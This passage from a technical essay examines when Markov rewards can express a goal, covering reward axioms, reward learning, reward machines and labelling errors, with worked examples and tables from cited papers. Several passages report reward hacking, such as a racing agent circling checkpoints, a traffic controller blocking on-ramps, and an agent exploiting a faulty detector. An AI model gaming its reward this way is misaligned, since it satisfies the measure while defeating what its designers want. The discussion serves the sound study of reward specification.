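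*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) had already repaired XOR, using what Bowling and colleagues describe as a simple procedure for constructing a new state. Its eleven authors include Bowling and all seven who published the original counterexample. Those who found the failure and those who explained it with axioms therefore agree on the remedy, and differ mainly on whether constructing a new state counts as part of the original problem.

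Memory does not help in the unreachable-state case. The good policy and the bad one produce the same history, so any machine that reads the history gives both the same rewards.

A designer who can add to the state can treat XOR as a modelling mistake, but the negative theorems apply as stated to a designer who must work with fixed sensors and a fixed learning program. To judge the reward hypothesis in general, it would help to know how much memory ordinary tasks need. If most need only a handful of machine states, the claim that a Markov reward exists on a slightly larger set of states is useful and probably true. If many need thousands, the claim may still be true, but it helps a designer little.

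### One known environment or all of them

Because Bowling and colleagues define goals without mentioning an environment, the reward in their Markov Reward Theorem works in every environment. If Alice's preferences meet the axioms, she can write the reward before she knows which building the robot will work in.

For Bowling and colleagues, the preferences that define a goal can depend on what happens but not on what could have happened. This excludes the instruction to always be able to return to the start, so Skalse and Abate's finding that no single reward expresses that instruction in every environment is consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

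A task about policies can also need different rewards in different environments. Abel and colleagues proved this only for rewards that depend on the state alone, and suspected it was true more widely. A small example confirms their suspicion for rewards that depend on the state and the action. Suppose a1 is the right action in both s0 and s1, and Alice ranks policies by the number of states where they choose the wrong action. Then π11 comes first, π12 and π21 tie, and π22 comes last. In environment X, the agent alternates between s0 and s1. In environment Y, it moves from s0 to s1 and stays there.

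Let d₀ be the extra reward for the right action in s0, and d₁ the extra reward for the right action in s1. The tie between π12 and π21 means that both mistakes must cost the same overall. With γ = 0.9, the requirements are:

- In X, d₀ = 0.9d₁, because each visit to s1 comes one step after a visit to s0.
- In Y, d₀ = 9d₁, because the agent visits s0 once and s1 at every later step, and 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9.

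Either equation is easy to satisfy alone, but both hold only if d₀ and d₁ are 0, and then all four policies tie. If Alice uses the reward that works in X, with d₀ = 0.9 and d₁ = 1, then in Y a mistake in s0 lowers the return by 0.9 and a mistake in s1 lowers it by 9.

A reward that also depends on the next state avoids this conflict, because the robot leaves s1 in X and stays there in Y, so Alice can assign different rewards. But her ranking is odd anyway if she cares about what the robot does, since in Y one mistake happens once and the other goes on forever. Treating them as equal makes more sense if she is inspecting the robot's program and wants as few wrong rules in it as possible. So the number of environments a reward can serve depends partly on whether Alice's preferences are about what the robot does or about the policy itself.

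Markov rewards look much more capable when each reward has to work in only one known environment. The designer can then list the rooms from which the robot can return, or choose a weight large enough to put one objective ahead of another for every deterministic policy. Neither method works if one reward must serve every environment. Skalse and Abate consider the single-environment standard contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning. Mapping the building and computing a reward from the map may still be reasonable for a robot that will spend years in one warehouse, but it is much less reasonable for a robot sold to a million homes. The choice of standard should depend on what the designer knows when writing the reward and how much work it takes to write another.

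### Whether a goal has to satisfy the axioms

Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor refute the reward hypothesis. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, is more critical. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, summarise its three arguments: the field has concentrated on formalising environments and has no formal theory of the agent; it treats learning as a search for a solution, though adaptation would describe it better; and scalar reward cannot capture everything we mean by goals. Abel co-wrote both *Three Dogmas* and the paper with Bowling, so one can accept the theorem and still doubt the hypothesis.

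If the axioms are binding, a goal that no reward can express is faulty, and the designer should revise it. Otherwise, the designer should keep the goal and use a different objective. Some of the five axioms may be binding even if others are not. The fifth is the easiest to reject, because it is not irrational to want a different action in each of two states. Completeness and independence are harder cases, and Hamidi and Deacon argue that living things violate both.

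Hamidi, a computer scientist, and Deacon, an anthropologist, use the axioms to identify where biological goals differ from those the reward hypothesis was meant to describe. They say they are not contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. In their account, an organism's ultimate goal is to survive long enough to reproduce, and its other goals, such as keeping its temperature, acidity and salt within limits, serve that one.

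They argue that the ultimate goal violates completeness. Evolution keeps producing organisms that live in different ways, and no single scale ranks grass against grasshoppers. Survival is also a threshold that an organism either meets or doesn't, and they conclude that such a criterion can't completely order outcomes.

Neither point is convincing. Completeness concerns the preferences of whoever has the goal. A grasshopper's own preferences may be complete even if nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers, and evolution has no preferences. A threshold does give a complete ordering, with two levels. Every history in which the organism survives is better than every history in which it doesn't, and histories within each level tie. A reward of 1 for surviving and 0 otherwise expresses this ordering, and its expected value is the probability of survival.

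Choices in which people seem to have no ranking at all pose a stronger challenge to completeness. Suppose Alice cannot choose between a just verdict and a merciful one. If she is indifferent, a small improvement to the just verdict should make her choose it. If she still can't choose, she isn't indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete. Bowling and colleagues note that Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness in 1962. He showed that, for finitely many outcomes and under suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility still gives a higher number to whichever option she prefers. An agent that maximises this utility never chooses an option when she prefers another available one. However, the utility also ranks the pairs of options that she left unranked.

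Hamidi and Deacon's argument about independence is better. They concede that having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine hunger, thirst and temperature into one number, and the state can record which drive is urgent. But they argue that bodily variables have lethal limits, so a drive acts as a requirement to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. Their example is gathering food while keeping risk below a survival limit. This is a constrained MDP, which can violate independence, and its best policy may have to be random, such as foraging at random half the time.

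The argument works if the budget limits an average. But a lethal temperature kills any animal that reaches it, whatever happens to other animals or would have happened on another day. If the state includes body temperature, a scalar reward can penalise death directly, and independence holds. Hamidi and Deacon need evidence for moving from lethal limits, which apply to each life, to a constraint on expected risk.

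An experiment could help decide between the positions. Suppose foraging for a day carries a 4% risk of death, resting carries none, and an animal has a budget of 2%. It should forage half the time. Now add a 1% risk of death that it faces whether it forages or rests. To stay within the budget, it has to cut its foraging to about a quarter of the time. Independence predicts no change, because the new danger mixes the same bad outcome into both options. It would not be enough to observe that the animal appears to forage at random, since its behaviour might vary with hunger or with something the experimenter hasn't measured. The experimenter would also have to make sure that the animal can't infer anything about the risk of foraging from the extra danger.

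Hamidi and Deacon also cite findings that different dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward, that separate pathways carry signals about the body's state, and that artificial agents made of competing "selves" did better in changing environments than agents with a single reward. These findings are relevant to how brains compute and which designs learn well, but they do not show that the resulting preferences violate independence, because many separate signals can contribute to one weighted sum.

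In their September 2026 paper, Abel and Ho say that a reward expresses a preference only when combined with two rules, one for combining rewards into values and one for deriving preferences between policies from those values. Bowling and colleagues' theorem depends on one choice of each rule, and Abel and Ho suspect that many other choices remain unexplored.

These choices can change how two policies compare. Suppose that, without discounting, one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on forever, so its running total alternates between 1 and 0. Another earns 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so its total stays at 0.5. The lead changes at every step, so Bowling and colleagues' rule for comparing policies leaves them unranked, even though Alice has a complete ranking of finite histories. If the rule compared long-run averages instead, they would tie.

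Abel and Ho also give a reason for combining goals before working out how to act on them. In one situation, a rat wants a large cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the same large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two best routes sends it straight to the large cheese, past both small ones. Combining the goals first gives a route that collects all three. Scalar rewards are convenient here because the designer can add them. But if the rat gets credit only for collecting all three, adding up a reward for each cheese does not express the goal, and the reward has to depend on what the rat has already collected.

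Abel and Ho compare "goal languages" by what they can express and by what they make easier, such as dynamic programming. Markov rewards do well on ease of computation and less well on expressiveness. They list average reward as more expressive than Markov reward, but Subramani and colleagues showed that average reward cannot distinguish policies that differ only early in a run, while discounted Markov rewards can. Abel and Ho also overstate the main negative result of the 2021 paper, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. The original theorem is only that some environments have such a set. A one-state environment does not, because a reward of 1 for each good action and 0 for each bad one expresses any set of acceptable policies.

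Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy, if any, and whether to start from rewards or from preferences. Starting from rewards makes computation easy, but the designer may discover late that no reward expresses what they wanted. Starting from preferences avoids this problem, but the designer may have to specify far more than they can write down, such as the 2,046 utilities needed for ten steps of a two-state environment.

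## When the formalism itself causes misspecification

A designer can end up with a bad reward by choosing badly from a class that contains a good one, or by working in a class that contains none. Alice makes the first mistake if she wants the delivery robot inside the office but rewards it for every step it spends near the office door. The robot may wait outside forever, although a reward for going in would have worked. She makes the second mistake when she looks for a Markov reward over rooms for the coffee errand.

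We can tell the two apart by asking whether the error would remain even with unlimited data and care. Suppose Alice can watch the robot in every situation, revise the reward as often as she likes and never make a slip. She would soon stop rewarding the robot for waiting at the door, but no Markov reward over rooms would make the coffee errand the single best plan. Statisticians similarly distinguish estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate, from approximation error, which doesn't.

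Whether the formalism causes the misspecification depends on what Alice can change. If she can add "has coffee" to the state, a good Markov reward exists, and failing to find it is an ordinary mistake.

### Fitting a reward to two choices

The difference is easiest to see when a program learns the reward from examples. Suppose each episode consists of two choices between options 1 and 2, and is good only if the choices differ, as in the earlier XOR example. This time, Alice labels good episodes 1 and bad episodes 0. The program fits four numbers, one for each option at each step, and predicts an episode's label by adding the two numbers for the options chosen.

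Alice first labels three episodes: 11 gets 0, 12 gets 1 and 21 gets 1. A reward of 0 for option 1 and 1 for option 2, at either step, fits all three labels. It gives the unseen episode 22 a total of 2, so an agent that maximises this reward will choose 22, whose true label is 0. Any other rewards for the individual steps that fit the three labels also give 22 a total of 2. As before, the totals for 11 and 22 must add up to the same number as those for 12 and 21, so the total for 22 is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.

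So far, the cause could be a missing label. Alice now adds that label, giving 22 a 0. No four numbers fit all four labels. The program's least-squares fit, which minimises the sum of the squared errors, predicts 0.5 for every episode, so the reward no longer gives the agent any reason to prefer one episode to another.

Labelling more episodes changes the fit only if it changes the proportions. The table shows what least squares predicts for several mixtures.

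| Labels in the data | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No labels for 22 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 22 a tenth as common as each of the others | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| All equally common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 ten times as common as each of the others | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Episode 22 still ranks first when it is rare. If 12 is very common, 12 ranks first and training would end well, but 21, which Alice likes just as much, ranks below both bad episodes. A million labels in any of these proportions would give the same predictions as a few dozen.

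A reward machine with two states fits all four labels exactly. It leaves its start state only if the first choice is option 2. Option 1 always earns 0. Option 2 earns 1 from the start state and −1 from the other state, which cancels the reward for the first choice.

A program that looks for the smallest reward machine would also go wrong with only the first three labels. A single state is enough to fit them, and a one-state machine is just a per-step reward, so it also predicts 2 for 22. Allowing memory doesn't make up for missing data, but it lets the program correct the machine once it has the fourth label, which is impossible with a sum of per-step rewards.

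Alice never has unlimited data, but she can test for noise by labelling the same episode many times. If her labels for 12 vary, some of the error is noise. If she always labels it 1 and the fitted reward still predicts 0.5, noise doesn't explain the error. Either the fitting program has failed or the class is too small, and she can check which by fitting a model with memory to the same labels.

### What reward learning assumes

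Reward learning means fitting a reward to people's judgements instead of writing it by hand. Skalse and Abate point out that most reward learning algorithms fit a scalar Markov reward, so their results on multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks apply to reward learning too. In many situations, the reward model is therefore wrong before anyone collects data. Skalse and Abate also conclude that careful specification and reward shaping will sometimes not be enough, and that the designer then needs a different training method.

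Subramani and colleagues add that this assumption is often implicit in the design of the reward model, which takes one transition as input and outputs a number. Their example is a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that learned from human comparisons to do backflips in a simulator. They call for reward learning in other formalisms and describe the existing work on reward machines, LTL and average reward as preliminary.

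The Markov assumption is still common. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) learns a reward that depends on the current state and action. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) represents a trajectory as a sum of reward features instead of a list of transitions, which discards the order of the steps unless some feature records it.

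Both papers learn from comparisons and use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

1/(1 + e^(−(G(A) − G(B)))),

where G is the return. Comparisons don't rescue the two-choice example. Suppose Alice compares each good episode with each bad one equally often and always prefers the good one. The gap between 12 and 11 is the extra reward for option 2 at the second step. The gap between 21 and 22 is the same number with the opposite sign, so making one comparison come out right makes the other come out wrong. The other two comparisons conflict in the same way over the first step. The best fit sets both numbers to 0 and treats every comparison as a coin toss.

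No one seems to have bounded how much an agent could lose by using a Markov reward for a task that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate left this question open for tasks with several objectives. The nearest result is in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024), which covers arbitrary non-Markov rewards. The agent explores without seeing any rewards, then computes a policy from the data it recorded. With high probability, this policy is within ε + α of the best one, where α is the error of the planning method and ε shrinks as the agent explores more. But the planner uses the true non-Markov reward, so the theorem bounds how much exploration the agent needs, not how much it loses when a simpler reward replaces the true one.

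Small examples show that a general bound on the loss can't be very reassuring. In the choice between sweeping and delivering, a single reward that favours either task leads to a policy whose lower value is 0 instead of 0.5, so the agent loses everything it could have gained. In the two-choice task, the loss depends on how the reward is chosen. If the designer rewards option 1 at the first step and option 2 at the second, the agent loses nothing, but with the reward fitted without 22, it loses everything. A useful bound would need conditions on the task and on how the designer picks the approximation.

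Reward models for language models avoid part of this problem. They usually take a prompt and a complete response as input and output one score, so the score can depend on how the end of the response relates to its beginning. Such a model could learn all four labels in the two-choice example because its input includes both choices. The state in this setting is all the text so far, so a reward given at the last word is Markov in that state.

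The memory covers only the text that the reward model processes. If it processes one reply at a time, it can't detect whether the chatbot has contradicted something it wrote the day before. Scoring whole responses also doesn't help with goals about how often each response occurs. Suppose Alice wants a chatbot to answer "heads" exactly half the time when asked to toss a coin. As with sweeping and delivering, no choice of scores makes an even mixture the single best policy.

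Developers often also penalise the language model for moving away from a reference model's probabilities. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) notes that this can produce good behaviour even when the learned reward is flawed, if the reference model is good enough. The penalty can also make a fair toss the single best policy if the reference model already tosses fairly and both answers get the same score, but the objective is then no longer expected reward alone.

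### Learning rewards that depend on history

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) tested how much memory helps a model learn a reward from labelled trajectories. Each trajectory's only label was its total return, and the model had to assign a reward to every step so that the rewards added up to that return. Three of their models used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. A fourth model, the Markov baseline, had no memory.

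They built five tasks in which the agent's current state does not determine the reward:

- **Timer.** A treasure zone costs 1 per step for the first 50 steps and earns 1 per step after that.
- **Moving.** The treasure zone slides from side to side.
- **Key.** The treasure zone earns nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
- **Charger.** The treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone.
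- **Lunar Lander.** A spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

The Key task has the same structure as the coffee errand. Averaged over ten repeats, the mean squared error in predicted return on this task was 7.76 for the memoryless model and between 0.36 and 0.49 for the three models with memory. Taking square roots to return to the units of the return, the typical error was about 2.8 for the memoryless model and 0.6 to 0.7 for the others.

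Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the LSTM's summary as part of the state. Agents did best with the model that computes each reward from both the summary and the current step. On Lunar Lander, these agents earned about 200 from hovering when their performance peaked, while agents trained with the other two LSTM models almost never earned anything from it. All three models had memory, so memory alone was not enough to learn this later part of the task. On Timer and Lunar Lander, the best model's agents also did better than agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, which Early and colleagues suggest is because the learned summary was easier to use.

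They also tested faulty labels by swapping the labels of some trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% before the best model did as badly as the memoryless one did with perfect labels.

These experiments show that the second kind of error can be large and that a program can learn to correct it. They don't show how common it is, because Early and colleagues designed the tasks to need memory and a program supplied all the labels. Each task also required remembering at most two numbers, which a designer who knew the tasks could have added to the state by hand.

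Early and colleagues note that the hidden information may be in the human evaluator's mind rather than in the environment. For example, psychologists have found that people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. If Alice rates trajectories this way, a model with memory can learn this habit as if it were part of her goal. It would then predict her labels better than a Markov model does, but its reward could be further from what she wants on reflection.

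In *RLAF* (2025), an automaton, rather than a person, compares two stretches of behaviour, for instance by counting the subtasks completed and measuring the distance to the next one. The agent learns a reward from these comparisons. The paper includes a proof that the resulting policy is close to optimal for the true non-Markov objective. One of the proof's assumptions is that the class of rewards is expressive enough, which rules out the second kind of error.

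### The case that poor proxies do most of the damage

Many well-known reward failures look like the first kind of error. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a racing agent that loops through checkpoints forever to collect points and never finishes the race, and a traffic controller that raises the average speed on a motorway by blocking the on-ramps. They judge, without reporting a count, that overoptimistic rewards, which are too high for some transitions, account for most of the examples in a widely used list of reward hacking cases that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compiled in 2020.

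Their method repairs a designer's reward by adding a correction g(s, a, s′) to it. The agent trains on the current reward, a person compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, and the method learns a correction from the comparisons. This cycle then repeats. The fitting rule leaves the reward unchanged where it already ranks trajectories as the person does, and otherwise favors lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one. On a set of reward hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons.

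That is good evidence that a few targeted corrections can fix a poor proxy. It can't show how often a Markov correction would be enough, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that the true reward is a function of single transitions. They also generated the comparisons in their experiments from such a reward, so their benchmarks contain no errors of the second kind.

When the assumption fails, this sort of repair can fix one problem and cause another, as the two-choice task shows. Suppose the designer's reward is 1 for every use of option 2, so that 22 earns 2. Alice says she prefers 12. Lowering the reward for option 2 at the first step from 1 to −1 brings 22 down to 0 and leaves 12 at 1, but 21 falls from 1 to −1 and now ranks last. If repairs keep breaking something that used to work, the designer should suspect the class of rewards and not just the latest choice from it.

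Real cases can be hard to sort into the two kinds. If the racing agent's task is to finish the race, its failure is of the first kind: the reward was a poor proxy, since a reward for crossing the line is Markov. But the designer presumably wanted to teach the task by rewarding each checkpoint once, which depends on which checkpoints the agent has already passed. No Markov reward can do this if the state includes only the agent's position and speed, so the same failure is of the second kind with respect to the designer's teaching plan.

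No study seems to have measured how many documented failures come from poor proxies and how many from the limits of Markov rewards. Measuring this would require writing down the intended behaviour in each case, fixing the states, and checking whether some Markov reward would have produced that behaviour. The claim that poor proxies cause most failures is plausible, but for now it rests on the judgement of people who have read the cases.

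### Errors that reward machines add

Donnelly and colleagues argue that more expressive reward machines reduce misspecification, because a designer can state the task more precisely. Their experiments compared how well agents learned tasks that were already correctly specified, so they don't test this claim. A reward machine also has more parts than a Markov reward, and each part can be wrong.

**Faulty labels.** If a sensor fault affects a Markov reward, the agent gets the wrong reward only for that step. In a reward machine, the same fault can move the machine to the wrong state, and every later reward then depends on that state. Suppose a camera wrongly reports a cup on the robot's tray in 2% of steps. After 20 steps without coffee, there is a 33% chance that the machine has already moved to "has coffee", where it will stay until the robot reaches the office.

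The agent may also learn to exploit such faults. If the detector labels a plant pot in the hall as a cup, the quickest way to earn the reward is to drive past the pot. The test of unlimited data and care applies to labels as well. A better detector fixes the problem if the pot and a cup look different in the camera images, but no labelling function based on those images will work if the tray never appears in them.

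In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) measured the effect of labelling errors. They used a vision-language model to label each image with the events that had occurred. In the hardest of their three environments, a robot arm works with a drawer, a window, two lock buttons and a cube. The table shows the success rates in this environment, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Labels taken at face value | Labels weighed by reliability | True labels |
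|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both, then lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The second column comes from agents that keep a probability for each machine state and do not commit to one. For example, suppose the drawer is unlocked, it has a 5% chance of opening at a given step, and the model detects an open drawer 90% of the time but reports one falsely 2% of the time. When the model reports an open drawer, the probability that it really is open rises to

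(0.05 × 0.9)/(0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.70.

If opening the drawer is worth 1, the agent receives 0.70 for now, and later images raise or lower this amount. The method can also use facts about the environment. For example, a locked drawer can't open, so a report of an open drawer has no effect while the lock is certainly on.

This removed nearly all the damage on three of the four tasks. The exception was the closing task, the only one that requires recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, the events the model labelled least reliably. The method also requires the model's error rate for each event, which Parac and Ardon estimated from trajectories with true labels.

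They also added artificial errors to a simple grid world where the model's labels were almost perfect. On a task with ordering rules, flipping 2% of labels cut the success rate from 0.99 to 0.55 for agents that took labels at face value, and from 0.98 to 0.79 for agents that weighed the labels.

Splitting the task into events still worked much better than asking the same model to judge the whole task. On that ordering task without added errors, agents that relied on the model's judgment of the whole task almost never succeeded, even though their policies had memory. In a third environment, where the agent collects objects in 3D, success rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.93. Using true labels made almost no difference there, so the failures must have come from something other than the labels.

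A reward machine with too few states brings back the second kind of error, because no choice of rewards and transitions will fit the task. One with too many states makes the first kind more likely. If an episode consists of 20 choices between two options, a per-step reward needs 40 numbers, whereas a machine that records the whole history can give each of the 1,048,576 possible episodes its own total reward. Such a machine can fit any set of labels, but those labels don't constrain the totals for episodes that Alice hasn't labelled. The Markov assumption is strong, but it is also why a few labels can determine the rewards of many other episodes.

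A machine with more states than it needs does not always reduce the agent's reward. With Dewidar and Umili's neural reward machine, agents with 5 machine states and agents with 30 earned almost the same reward. In this design, a network turns each observation into probabilities for the possible symbols, and tables of probabilities determine the next machine state and the reward. Training adjusts the network and the tables to predict the rewards the agent received, while a temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 so that the machine behaves like an ordinary automaton.

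However, the environment already gave the correct history-dependent rewards, and the learner only had to discover their structure. The method helps an agent understand a good reward, but the designer still has to provide that reward.

**Mistranslated instructions.** A language model can now write a reward machine from a sentence. Parac and Ardon had one do this for 12 tasks, ten times each. It first listed the relevant events and then built a machine from them. In 114 of the 120 runs, the machine gave the same rewards as an expert's machine on every possible sequence of events. The other six machines were malformed, which is less worrying than a well-formed machine that gives the wrong rewards, because a program can detect a malformed machine and try again. When the language model received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct.

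These figures are encouraging, but the instructions were short and explicit, such as visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. The model also received a description of the environment and its physical constraints. Parac and Ardon trained their agents with the expert-written machines, so their success rates don't reflect translation errors.

Everyday instructions leave more unspecified. "Fetch coffee, then go to the office" does not specify what happens if the robot enters the office first. One reward machine might end the episode with no reward, while another might ignore the visit and let the robot continue. Both are well formed and consistent with the instruction, so comparing a generated machine with an expert's shows only whether they encode the same reading, and somebody has to ask Alice whether that reading is the right one.
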